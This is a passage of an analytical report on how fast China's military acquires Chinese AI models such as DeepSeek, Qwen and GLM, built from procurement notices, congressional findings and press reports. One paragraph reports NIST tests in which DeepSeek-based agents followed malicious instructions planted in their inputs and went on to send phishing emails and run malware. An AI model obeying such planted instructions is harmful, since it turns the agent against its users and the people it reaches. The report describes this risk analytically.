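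The material on Zhipu is in Annex A, which is less than a page long. According to IANS's summary, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The PLA created the Cyberspace Force in 2024, when it broke up an older service that had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare. The committees understand that the 1st Bureau's work includes cyber espionage, electronic warfare and intercepting communications. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the two sides discussed.

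American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that rests on credible, plausible information without enough corroboration for a higher rating. If the committees mean the same thing, they think a channel probably exists but accept that they could be wrong. The published text does not support a firmer conclusion, but the committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so their evidence may be stronger than what they published. The chairmen, both Republicans, were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and a military connection helps that case. These are not reasons to doubt that the visits happened, but outsiders have to take both the visits and the committees' interpretation of them on trust. A researcher could in principle find and check the procurement notices in the same report.

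By August, the weights of GLM-5.2 had been public for about two months, so a cyber espionage bureau would not have needed to visit Zhipu to get them. If the visits took place as described, the visitors presumably wanted something that was not on the internet. They might have been customers discussing an installation, or they might have wanted engineers to adapt a published model to their work, or information about a model still in training. They could also have come to warn the company about foreign spies, as security officials in most countries do with firms they consider important.

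Only some of these would give the PLA faster access to a leading model. Paid help with an installation would shorten the last part of the military lag, much as it does for a bank. A look at an unreleased model would be the early access that critics of fusion fear, and Zhipu's newest models are good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that a cyber unit would want that access. The visitors' bureau collects foreign communications, so it can very probably make requests under the National Intelligence Law. But there is no evidence that it made such a request, or that Zhipu gave it anything.

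According to *Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German summary of an investigation by the Bloomberg news agency, four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, the British security service, believes has links to Chinese intelligence. This makes contact between the company and the intelligence services more plausible. However, jointly funding a research project is very different from handing over a commercial model, and Chinese academics in this field often have several state sponsors.

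### Does ownership predict military use?

If state shareholders brought laboratories and the PLA together, military demand should be highest for models from the companies in which the state holds the largest stakes, and Zhipu's models would rank near the top.

The tenders that IANS describes suggest the opposite. GLM appears in the one from October 2024 but in none of the four from 2026, although the state's stake in Zhipu had grown since 2024. DeepSeek appears in all four of the 2026 tenders and Alibaba's Qwen in three. In May 2026 the military asked for comments on a project to run four model families on an internal network with no internet access. It named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI) and MiniMax, but not GLM, although Zhipu had strong open-weight models by then.

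Five notices are a poor sample. The committees chose them for a report about Chinese models in American products, in which DeepSeek and Qwen were bound to be prominent, and a classified contract for GLM would not appear. If the 1st Bureau is a customer, Zhipu's most important military work may be hidden from public view. I would not use the notices to rank laboratories by military use, but they are better evidence that a laboratory can attract military buyers without having local governments as shareholders.

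DeepSeek is the clearest example. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and PLA units were already asking for its models in 2025. Even if a state fund bought shares in 2026, the military demand came first. State investment might still matter later, particularly if DeepSeek stopped publishing its best weights, because the PLA would then need the company's consent to use them and a state investor could press for it.

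iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in Hefei, fits the ownership theory better. Its largest shareholder is China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, and it has military customers. But iFlytek was a leading Chinese supplier of speech recognition and machine translation long before chatbots, and an army that listens to foreign radio traffic has obvious uses for both. The product explains the sales at least as well as the shareholder does. China Mobile's stake may have reassured military buyers, who prefer suppliers they regard as politically safe, though that would be an advantage in winning contracts and would not entitle the PLA to a model before other customers.

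The PLA has also used models from companies that Beijing has no stake in and no legal power over. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, concludes that the PLA and the defence industry have very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Zhipu and Alibaba. Meta had published its models' weights, which was enough to give the PLA access. Quality and availability seem to predict military interest better than state shareholding does, at least for the uses that appear in public sources.

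## DeepSeek: from public release to military tenders

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, it roughly matched o1, the best model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek's name appeared in Chinese military procurement records within weeks. The steps from public release towards military use are better dated for DeepSeek than for any other Chinese laboratory.

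Most of the dates come from reviews of procurement notices. Recorded Future covered PLA and defence-industry records up to late May 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written by Sunny Cheung and Lau (2025) for the Jamestown Foundation, covered about six months of notices. (Sunny Cheung is not the Cheung who wrote about Xi's integrated strategic system.) Reuters published its own review of papers, patents and tenders in the same month, October 2025, and The Jerusalem Post carried it. McFaul and Bresnick added notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). IANS summarised the notices in the House report, and The Independent described the first use in a military hospital. Charles Sun's essay *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) is the source for the February 2026 penalty notice.

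| Date | Event | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | Release | |
| February 2025 | First procurement record naming DeepSeek, from the PLA or the defence industry | Probably a request | Recorded Future |
| February 2025 | The arms maker Norinco shows its P60 vehicle, "powered by DeepSeek" | Claim | Reuters |
| March 2025 | A military hospital authorises R1-70B to advise doctors | Documented use | The Independent |
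| March 2025 | A unit in Anhui wants DeepSeek in a cyber training system | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| March 2025 | The contractor TRS announces that its defence software now includes R1 | Claim | Recorded Future |
| May 2025 | A PLA laboratory wants sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for DeepSeek and Qwen models | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | A designer of naval fighters says his team uses DeepSeek | Claim | Cheung and Lau |
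| August 2025 | A unit wants DeepSeek for translation, document drafting and flight-path analysis | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| By October 2025 | Private firms have won most contracts for DeepSeek tools | Award | Cheung and Lau |
| January 2026 | The PLA wants servers for a command system using DeepSeek and Qwen | Request | IANS |
| February 2026 | The PLA bans the integrator 100 Trust for a year | Penalty notice | Sun |
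| April 2026 | DeepSeek publishes a preview of V4 | Release | |
| May 2026 | The PLA invites comments on running four model families, DeepSeek's among them, on an internal network | Request | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | The PLA wants DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records | Request | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | The PLA wants DeepSeek for a cyber range | Request | IANS |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek publishes the finished V4-Pro | Release | |

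### What the dates are worth

The PLA or one of its suppliers reacted in less than six weeks if the February record concerned R1, and in about two months at most if it concerned V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek had published in late December.

Interest grew quickly after that. Recorded Future found more than 150 references to DeepSeek by late May, far more than to GLM or Qwen, though many came from the same documents. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Still, the volume was small. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Sun says they found "hundreds" of DeepSeek tenders, but seems to have confused these with the several hundred tenders of all kinds that Cheung examined.

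The best evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek comes from hospitals. The general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, the PLA command that defends Beijing, said it had authorised the R1-70B version to suggest treatment plans to doctors, and that all the data stayed on local servers. The South China Morning Post covered the PLA's hospital use on 23 March, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). If authorisation counts as the end point, the military lag for this version was about nine weeks at most. A hospital is an easy place to start, because a doctor can ignore a bad suggestion. Bresnick, quoted by The Independent, said such settings give the PLA a "controlled environment for experimentation". The public record contains no confirmed use of DeepSeek in combat.

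Norinco's P60 vehicle is much weaker evidence, although Party officials promoted it as an early success. It can supposedly carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco is a state-owned manufacturer, not part of the PLA, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built. Manufacturers don't design military vehicles around models that are only a few weeks old, so DeepSeek presumably handles a separate function, such as interpreting orders, that Norinco could add late.

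TRS may be a better guide to how quickly updates arrive. The company sells software that collects and analyses published material for intelligence purposes. According to its annual report, it began building on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, nine months before R1, and its customers for the resulting intelligence tool include two PLA universities. In March 2025, seven weeks after R1's release, it announced that it had added R1. Recorded Future warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate, and the announcement does not show which customers received the update. But if suppliers can upgrade systems the PLA has already bought, the PLA may get new models without a new tender, and tender dates would then overstate how long it takes to get them.

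The two cyber entries in the table may describe the same project. Both notices list the same functions, in the same words, for systems that would let military personnel practise network operations, including offensive ones. McFaul and Bresnick date theirs to March 2025 and place the unit in Anhui Province. IANS gives 10 July without a year or a place, though in a news story from November 2026 that would normally mean July 2026. Unless one of the sources has the date wrong, there were two notices. The shared wording could mean that the Anhui unit advertised again or that another unit copied its specification. If it was the same project and the July notice dates from 2026, the unit was still looking for a supplier sixteen months after its first notice, even though anyone could download the model in an afternoon.

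### From a download to a working system

Obtaining the model is the easy step. An engineer can download the weights over an ordinary internet connection and copy them to a disk. DeepSeek's V4 models carry the standard MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), as did R1. The licence lets a supplier change the model and resell it.

But a staff officer can't do much with the model's weights alone. Someone has to supply a server, install the software that runs the model, connect the model to the unit's documents and keep the system working. Few units are likely to have people who can do all this, so they hire an integrator.

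Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, according to Cheung and Lau. It is a private company of 266 people in Taiyuan. It has clearance for classified projects and is the only wholly private firm in a state programme to replace foreign computer equipment with Chinese products. Its defence contracts run to tens of millions of yuan and all appear to be for AI hardware. The PLA was probably paying mainly for servers to run DeepSeek, since the model was free.

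The servers use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Engineers have to adapt a model written for Nvidia chips before it runs well on Ascend, which could add weeks or months to the military lag. DeepSeek has largely removed this delay for its newest models. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adapted V4 to Ascend in time for its April 2026 release. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026), DeepSeek did this with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon, and did not give Nvidia or AMD the early access that Western chipmakers usually get. Huawei therefore probably had some version of V4 before the public did. There is no evidence that Huawei passed it to the PLA, but an integrator with Ascend servers could start work almost as soon as the weights came out.

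Buying enough chips is harder. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, to run its models, not train them. Filling that order may take more than a year because Huawei is short of advanced memory, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (2026). A PLA unit needs only a few servers, but it is competing for the same chips unless officials give it priority.

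Finally, the integrator moves the server onto the isolated network, where DeepSeek can neither switch the model off nor update it. A unit that installed R1 in the spring of 2025 still has R1 until someone brings in a newer model and the unit tests it, so installing the first model quickly does not guarantee that the PLA keeps up with later releases.

The PLA can also have trouble finding reliable integrators. On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of the Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified documents in a bid. It barred the company, its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid from all military procurement for a year. Sun thinks the speed that helps small private firms beat state-owned ones also tempts them to promise more than they can deliver. That is plausible, but one firm is limited evidence. It is unclear from the notice whether the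 false documents concerned a DeepSeek project, or whether 100 Trust's existing systems work. The ban prevents one of the PLA's main suppliers of such systems from winning new military business until February 2027.

### Which DeepSeek?

"DeepSeek" can mean models of very different sizes. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. DeepSeek released it with six smaller models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. It made these by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. For the 70-billion version, DeepSeek retrained Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on answers written by R1. The military hospital's "R1-70B" is almost certainly this model.

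The same is probably true of the "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request, in which a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures, according to McFaul and Bresnick. US export rules bar the sale of H100s to China, and it is unclear whether the laboratory got any.

The laboratory probably chose the 70-billion-parameter model because it wanted to retrain it on specialist data, not because it lacked chips. The sixteen H100s it asked for have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 in total, which is enough to hold the full R1 at a little under 700 gigabytes. Running the smaller model takes only about 140 gigabytes, or two chips. Retraining all of its weights takes roughly eight times as much, about 1,120 gigabytes, which is close to what the laboratory requested.

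Memory is a tighter limit for a unit that has only one server. A typical machine with eight of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips has 512 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the full R1 but plenty for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The 70-billion-parameter model scored lower than the full R1 in DeepSeek's own tests at release. It answered 65% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 72% for the full R1. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the scores were 70% and 80%. The smaller model did slightly better than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, while the full R1 was close to o1, which came out that December. By this rough measure, choosing the smaller model put a unit about three months further behind the American frontier. The gap is probably larger for some work, because small models store fewer facts and tend to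 go wrong in long tasks.

The military lag after R1's release was about nine weeks, but a headline that the PLA had adopted "DeepSeek" overstates how good the hospital's model was.

The newer V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of those eight-chip Ascend servers. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and takes up 160 gigabytes, according to Willison. A unit that could run only the 70-billion-parameter model in 2025 would have enough memory for V4-Flash, though the software would also have to support its older chips. The published accounts of the 2026 notices identify the model families the PLA wanted but not the versions, so they don't show whether any unit has V4.

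### Doubts inside the PLA

DeepSeek has influential supporters in Chinese military research, including people at the National University of Defense Technology and at an institute that designs combat aircraft. Cheung and Lau found that the same institutions first want military testing to confirm DeepSeek's claimed savings in cost and time.

Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy are more sceptical. They think R1 is too big for small unmanned vehicles. They consider V3 compact enough, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The complaint about size is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, as Mahmood (2026) mentions in testimony to Congress, and the two models are the same size. Perhaps the researchers were judging a small distilled model under the name of a large one, in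 which case their results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's best work.

Defence research institutes report in their evaluations that response times vary and that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress. These evaluations use small samples, which undermines confidence in both the favourable and unfavourable results. Some analysts also fear that an opponent could study DeepSeek's published code for weaknesses, manipulate the model or make it leak data.

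American testing gives them some support. The US standards agency NIST built software agents on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, an R1 update from May 2025, and found these agents twelve times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Isolation reduces this risk for an office assistant on a closed network, which reads mostly the PLA's own documents. It helps much less with a tool like TRS's, which takes in foreign websites and social media, where an adversary can plant instructions.

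These doubts have not stopped the requests. But an army that takes the doubts seriously will test a model at length before using it with weapons, and the time spent testing counts toward the military lag. The nine-week figure from the hospital is probably a poor guide to the lag for command systems or drones.

### The American accusation

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. This is a stronger claim than that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese defence ministry answered Reuters' questions about military use.

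The word "willingly" matters because DeepSeek's engineers could give the PLA something that publication does not, by helping a unit tune a model or showing it one before release. The State Department gave no example of either. The suppliers that appear in the public reviews are integrators such as 100 Trust and TRS, who could do their work without DeepSeek's help. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published, but the accusation goes well beyond what the procurement records show.

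John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has written that DeepSeek's chatbot sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government classifies as military. People often confuse accusations about user data with the question of military access to models, but this one could be true even if the PLA gets models no sooner.

Beijing has responded more readily to the restrictions on DeepSeek than to the claim about its military links. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Her remarks,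 as reported there, do not mention the PLA.

### What needed fusion?

FDD presents PLA hospitals' use of DeepSeek as a success for military-civil fusion. Cheung and Lau similarly write that, given the policy, military deployment was only a matter of time. Neither source identifies a step that would have failed or taken longer without the policy.

The PLA did not need military-civil fusion to get the weights. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, and both told Congress that they had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Criminals have the same access. An attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House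 Homeland Security Committee.

Speed might be a better argument for fusion. Armies usually adopt software more slowly than civilian offices because they have more to protect, yet PLA procurement records named DeepSeek at about the same time as Chinese cities were adopting it. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that ports and the governments of Beijing and Shenzhen embraced models like it within two months of R1's release. Fusion may have made the PLA unusually quick to request DeepSeek, but politics may have contributed too. The Party was celebrating DeepSeek as a national triumph, so an officer who proposed using it in the spring of 2025 was taking very little risk. The rush among city governments, which have no part in weapons procurement, suggests that the enthusiasm was general.

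There is a stronger case that fusion helped the integrators. A private company in Taiyuan needs clearance and a way to reach military buyers, and fusion was meant to provide both. TRS showed its intelligence platform at a 2017 military-civil fusion exhibition hosted by the Central Military Commission's equipment department, so it had spent years getting to know its customers by the time R1 came out. But ordinary procurement also includes clearance for private suppliers and trade fairs, so fusion may have saved these firms some time without being essential.

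The move to Chinese chips owes more to Beijing's policy of replacing foreign equipment throughout the economy than to military-civil fusion. American export controls have pushed companies in the same direction. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips for these reasons, and the PLA benefits because its suppliers use the same chips. Banks and telephone companies benefit in the same way. Fusion would make a clear difference if officials gave military integrators priority when chips were scarce, but there is no public evidence that they have.

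DeepSeek's release of V4-Pro in August 2026 briefly showed what the PLA would face if the company did not publish its models' weights. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reports that the company launched the finished model on 13 August through its app, website and paid online service. At first, nobody outside DeepSeek could download it. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, did not know whether DeepSeek would publish the weights, then added an update when it did. Until then, a PLA unit would have needed DeepSeek's help to put the model on an isolated network.

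## Alibaba: does the military get models that are not published?

DeepSeek kept V4-Pro closed only briefly, but Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed for much longer, so it is a better test of military-civil fusion. Anyone can download published weights, so the policy gives the PLA faster access only if the PLA gets something more, such as the weights of a closed model, an early copy of an unfinished one, or help from the engineers who built it.

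Early access to a model can shorten the PLA's delay by no more than the time the laboratory holds the model back. In the earlier example, the PLA reached a given level of ability nine months after the American release. If the laboratory had handed over the weights three months before publishing them, the PLA would have been six months behind. The gain is largest for a model that the laboratory never releases, because nobody else can get it by waiting.

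### What Alibaba keeps closed

Alibaba has usually published its smaller Qwen models and sold the largest as an online service. When it launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025, with more than a trillion parameters, customers could use it only through Alibaba's website and cloud. The largest general-purpose Qwen3 model that anyone could download had 235 billion parameters. A PLA unit could download that model without dealing with Alibaba, but it had to go through Alibaba to use Qwen3-Max, the best Qwen model at the time.

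The division has since become less clear. Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than two trillion parameters, also comes in an open version, according to an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

Alibaba has commercial reasons both to publish its models and to withhold them. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese developers publish weights to get people to adopt their models, and that Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity. American companies, which keep most of their best models closed, earn far more from them. If Alibaba withholds a model, that is therefore no sign that it is reserving the model for the military.

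A closed model can also be used without an internet connection. Alibaba sells Apsara Stack, a version of its cloud that runs inside a customer's own data centre, and installing a closed model there would be fairly ordinary business. If the PLA and a bank bought the same installation on the same date, the PLA would have a closed model but no privileged access.

### The White House memo

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, but the newspaper did not specify the capabilities or operations involved, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) reports that the customer data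 Alibaba allegedly gave to the authorities and the PLA included IP addresses, wifi information and payment records. Barchart's *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military cyber operations*, a short item for investors, also mentions allegations that Alibaba provided AI services to the PLA and that employees passed on knowledge of "zero-day" flaws, which are software weaknesses that the maker does not yet know about.

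Only the AI services are relevant to how soon the PLA gets models, and the phrase "AI services" is too vague to help much. It could mean a private copy of Qwen3-Max, rented computers, or the kind of account that Alibaba sells to any business. Public reports on the memo don't identify a model or a delivery date.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the memo's claims. The Financial Times could not verify them and did not publish the full memo, and the White House did not respond to CNBC for its report *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims*. Alibaba called the assertions "completely false", but its denial can't settle the matter, because a company that had helped a military intelligence agency under the National Intelligence Law would have to keep that help secret.

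In *Moolenaar: Alibaba Shouldn't Have Access to U.S. Markets and Innovation* (2025), a statement published by the committee he chairs, John Moolenaar argued that Alibaba "has no choice" but to surrender customer data and software flaws. Chinese rules support his claim about the flaws. Since September 2021, they have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. No comparable rule requires a laboratory to hand over its models.

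### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence act. Alibaba was one of 65 additions, many of them subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the Pentagon had published the update in February but soon withdrew it. Since 30 June the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying from them through third parties follows in 2027.

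*Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Didi Tang, 2026) reports the Pentagon's stated grounds for the listing. The Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that manages state assets, and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba answered in a lawsuit that it has no relationship with the commission and that every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its petition reads. This seems a fair objection to the published reasoning, although the government may also hold secret evidence. Neither ground refers to an AI model, so we can learn very little from the listing about military access to Qwen.

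Alibaba was still on the list in late October 2026 and was fighting the designation in court. On 26 October a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction that bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The ruling helps Alibaba keep lobbyists in Washington but does not address whether the company helps the PLA. In a separate case, an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support its listing, and told a lower court to reconsider.

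An Alibaba spokesperson told Global Times that the company is not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Alibaba also denies having any military ties or holding any military certification. These denials could be true even if thousands of PLA officers used Qwen every day, because an integrator can download the open versions and do the certified work itself.

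### Two requests for Qwen

The procurement notices fit that arrangement fairly well. IANS reports that in January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek. A command information system gathers reports from the field, displays them to commanders and carries their orders back. The buyer wanted machines for programmers to build such a system, not a model to advise a general in battle.

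Alibaba's best Qwen model was closed in January, so it matters which version the buyer wanted. Notices of this kind usually refer to a family of models, and Qwen covers both the closed flagship and the published models. The request for servers suggests that the buyer planned to run the models itself. The inclusion of DeepSeek also points towards published weights, since DeepSeek had no closed flagship at the time. The wording would also fit a private installation of Qwen3-Max, but doesn't require one. An earlier notice, from May 2025, is clearer because the PLA laboratory asking for Nvidia chips wanted Qwen-32B, and Alibaba had published its models of that size.

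In May 2026 the PLA went further and asked for four model families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, to run on an internal network without internet access. It planned to use them to write software and build AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The notice was a request for comments, which comes even earlier than a tender, when the buyer is still consulting possible suppliers before settling its requirements.

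All four developers had published weights by then. Neither ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most widely used models in China, nor Baidu's ERNIE appears in the notices IANS describes. Both companies keep their leading models closed. If fusion routinely gave the PLA access to closed models, one would expect units to ask for these too, but the sample is too small and selective to settle the point.

### Why an isolated network needs the weights

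A developer's cloud service is a poor fit for an isolated network because every question has to travel to the developer's computers, and the question itself may be secret. For example, an officer who asks how long a convoy needs to reach a certain port reveals something about the plan. The developer can also change the model overnight, so software that a unit has tested may behave differently. If a cable were cut, the unit would lose access to the model entirely.

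A unit that holds the model's weights avoids these problems and can retrain the model on classified documents, but it has to run its own servers. Most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the PLA's own premises, which suggests that military buyers are usually willing to do so.

Some PLA work is evidently not too secret to run on outside computers. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on an outside supercomputer, roughly what 1,100 processor cores provide in a year. For such work, a unit could use a closed Qwen model through Alibaba's cloud on the day it launches, much as any other customer could.

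### No public case

No public source shows the PLA receiving a closed or unreleased Chinese model. The closest evidence suggests only that it may have sought closed ones. The October 2024 notice for GLM may have referred to Zhipu's closed flagship, and McFaul and Bresnick have seen requests for models from iFlytek, which has kept most of its Spark models closed. Both companies install models for paying customers, so even a completed purchase would be ordinary procurement. There is only suspicion that the PLA gets unreleased models, based mostly on the Cyberspace Force's reported visits to Zhipu.

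A transfer of an unreleased model to the PLA might well leave no public trace. The PLA advertises purchases partly to find out who can supply something and at what price, but only its developer could supply an unreleased model. The PLA does publish notices of some sole-source purchases, though presumably not when they would reveal a secret capability. The weights fit on a few disks, which a courier could deliver by hand. Help from engineers would be even harder to detect, since it might involve only a few meetings and phone calls.

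The silence in the public record is fairly good evidence against routine early access across the PLA. If hospitals, academies and logistics offices were all getting unreleased models, someone would probably have mentioned it in a paper, a patent or a job advertisement. The silence is poor evidence about a few secretive units, since a single cyber bureau would have fewer people to keep the secret and could keep such an arrangement quiet for years.

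The PLA probably has no secret state model to rely on either. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government, so a top unpublished model would have to come from a company like Alibaba.

### If China stopped publishing

In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The talks covered closed and more open models, including some not yet released, though any limits might apply only to future models. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed stricter rules that would bar developers from releasing the most sensitive models to the public, or let them offer those models only within China.

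The draft export controls of 16 October are milder. They cover 23 AI technologies and apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to using them through apps, websites or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Rong explains that a model counts as restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. Qwen3.8-Max meets the size threshold, but its open version is exempt because the draft leaves out technology that is already public. The exemption does not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

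The word "already" excludes new models that their developers have not yet posted. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If developers must now register before they publish, officials will learn about strong models before the public does, and could delay their release or tell the PLA about them. There is no evidence that officials have done either.

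The draft would also ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence, as Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Officials evidently expect these agents to be worth protecting, but developers can build a defence agent on a published model.

A general halt to publication still looks unlikely. The draft includes a promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports, and the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu published its model, although it was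 an obvious candidate to hold back if Beijing had been ready to reserve any model for its own cyber forces.

If publication stopped, the PLA would keep the models it had downloaded, but they would become outdated. Its access to newer models would depend on the kind of restriction. If China blocked only foreign access and let approved Chinese firms have the weights, integrators could continue much as before. The PLA would get new models no sooner than it does now, but foreign armies and companies would lose access to them. The security checks needed to stop the weights from leaking abroad might hurt small integrators.

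If laboratories stopped publishing their models, the PLA would need a laboratory's cooperation to get each new one. In the earlier example, a contract that took six months to agree and carry out would put the PLA thirteen months behind the American release instead of nine. The state's powers, which now make little difference, would then matter a great deal. Officials could press Alibaba to sell, a state shareholder could support them, and a military intelligence agency could try to invoke its legal powers. With enough pressure, the PLA might get a model the day Alibaba finished it, before paying customers did.

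Officials would probably reserve that kind of pressure for a few important units, such as the Cyberspace Force. A military hospital would have to use the last published Qwen model until someone negotiated a contract that covered the hospital.

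## PLA contract awards in 2023 and 2024: who supplies military AI

Few notices name DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM, and most of those were found by people searching for those names. Contract awards are a better starting point for finding out whom the PLA normally pays for AI. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, and they believe no public study has used a larger set.

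To find the notices, the researchers first searched a much larger body of procurement documents using several hundred Chinese keywords, from "neural network" to "swarm". They then classified each candidate in two ways, by checking its title against a second set of keywords and by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compare the notice with a written definition. If the two methods agreed, the researchers accepted the result. If not, a person read the notice and decided. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the winner, the price and the losing bids, and checked a sample by hand.

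Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers software, hardware that may carry or enable AI, and the collection or labelling of data, so a drone can count as an AI purchase. It excludes medical systems, so a PLA hospital that bought a language model for its doctors would not appear, although hospitals later provided the best evidence of DeepSeek in use. The keyword lists name only one commercial family of language models, Huawei's Pangu, but general terms such as "large model" should have caught the others.

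### Many small firms, and most of the money to state ones

A total of 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked up those with two or more, and credited a firm's contracts to its parent if the firm described itself as part of a larger group. They sorted the resulting 338 organisations into state-owned enterprises (companies that report state ownership), nontraditional vendors (companies that do not), and research institutions (usually universities or institutes).

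| Category | Organisations | Contracts | Declared value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | over 400 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

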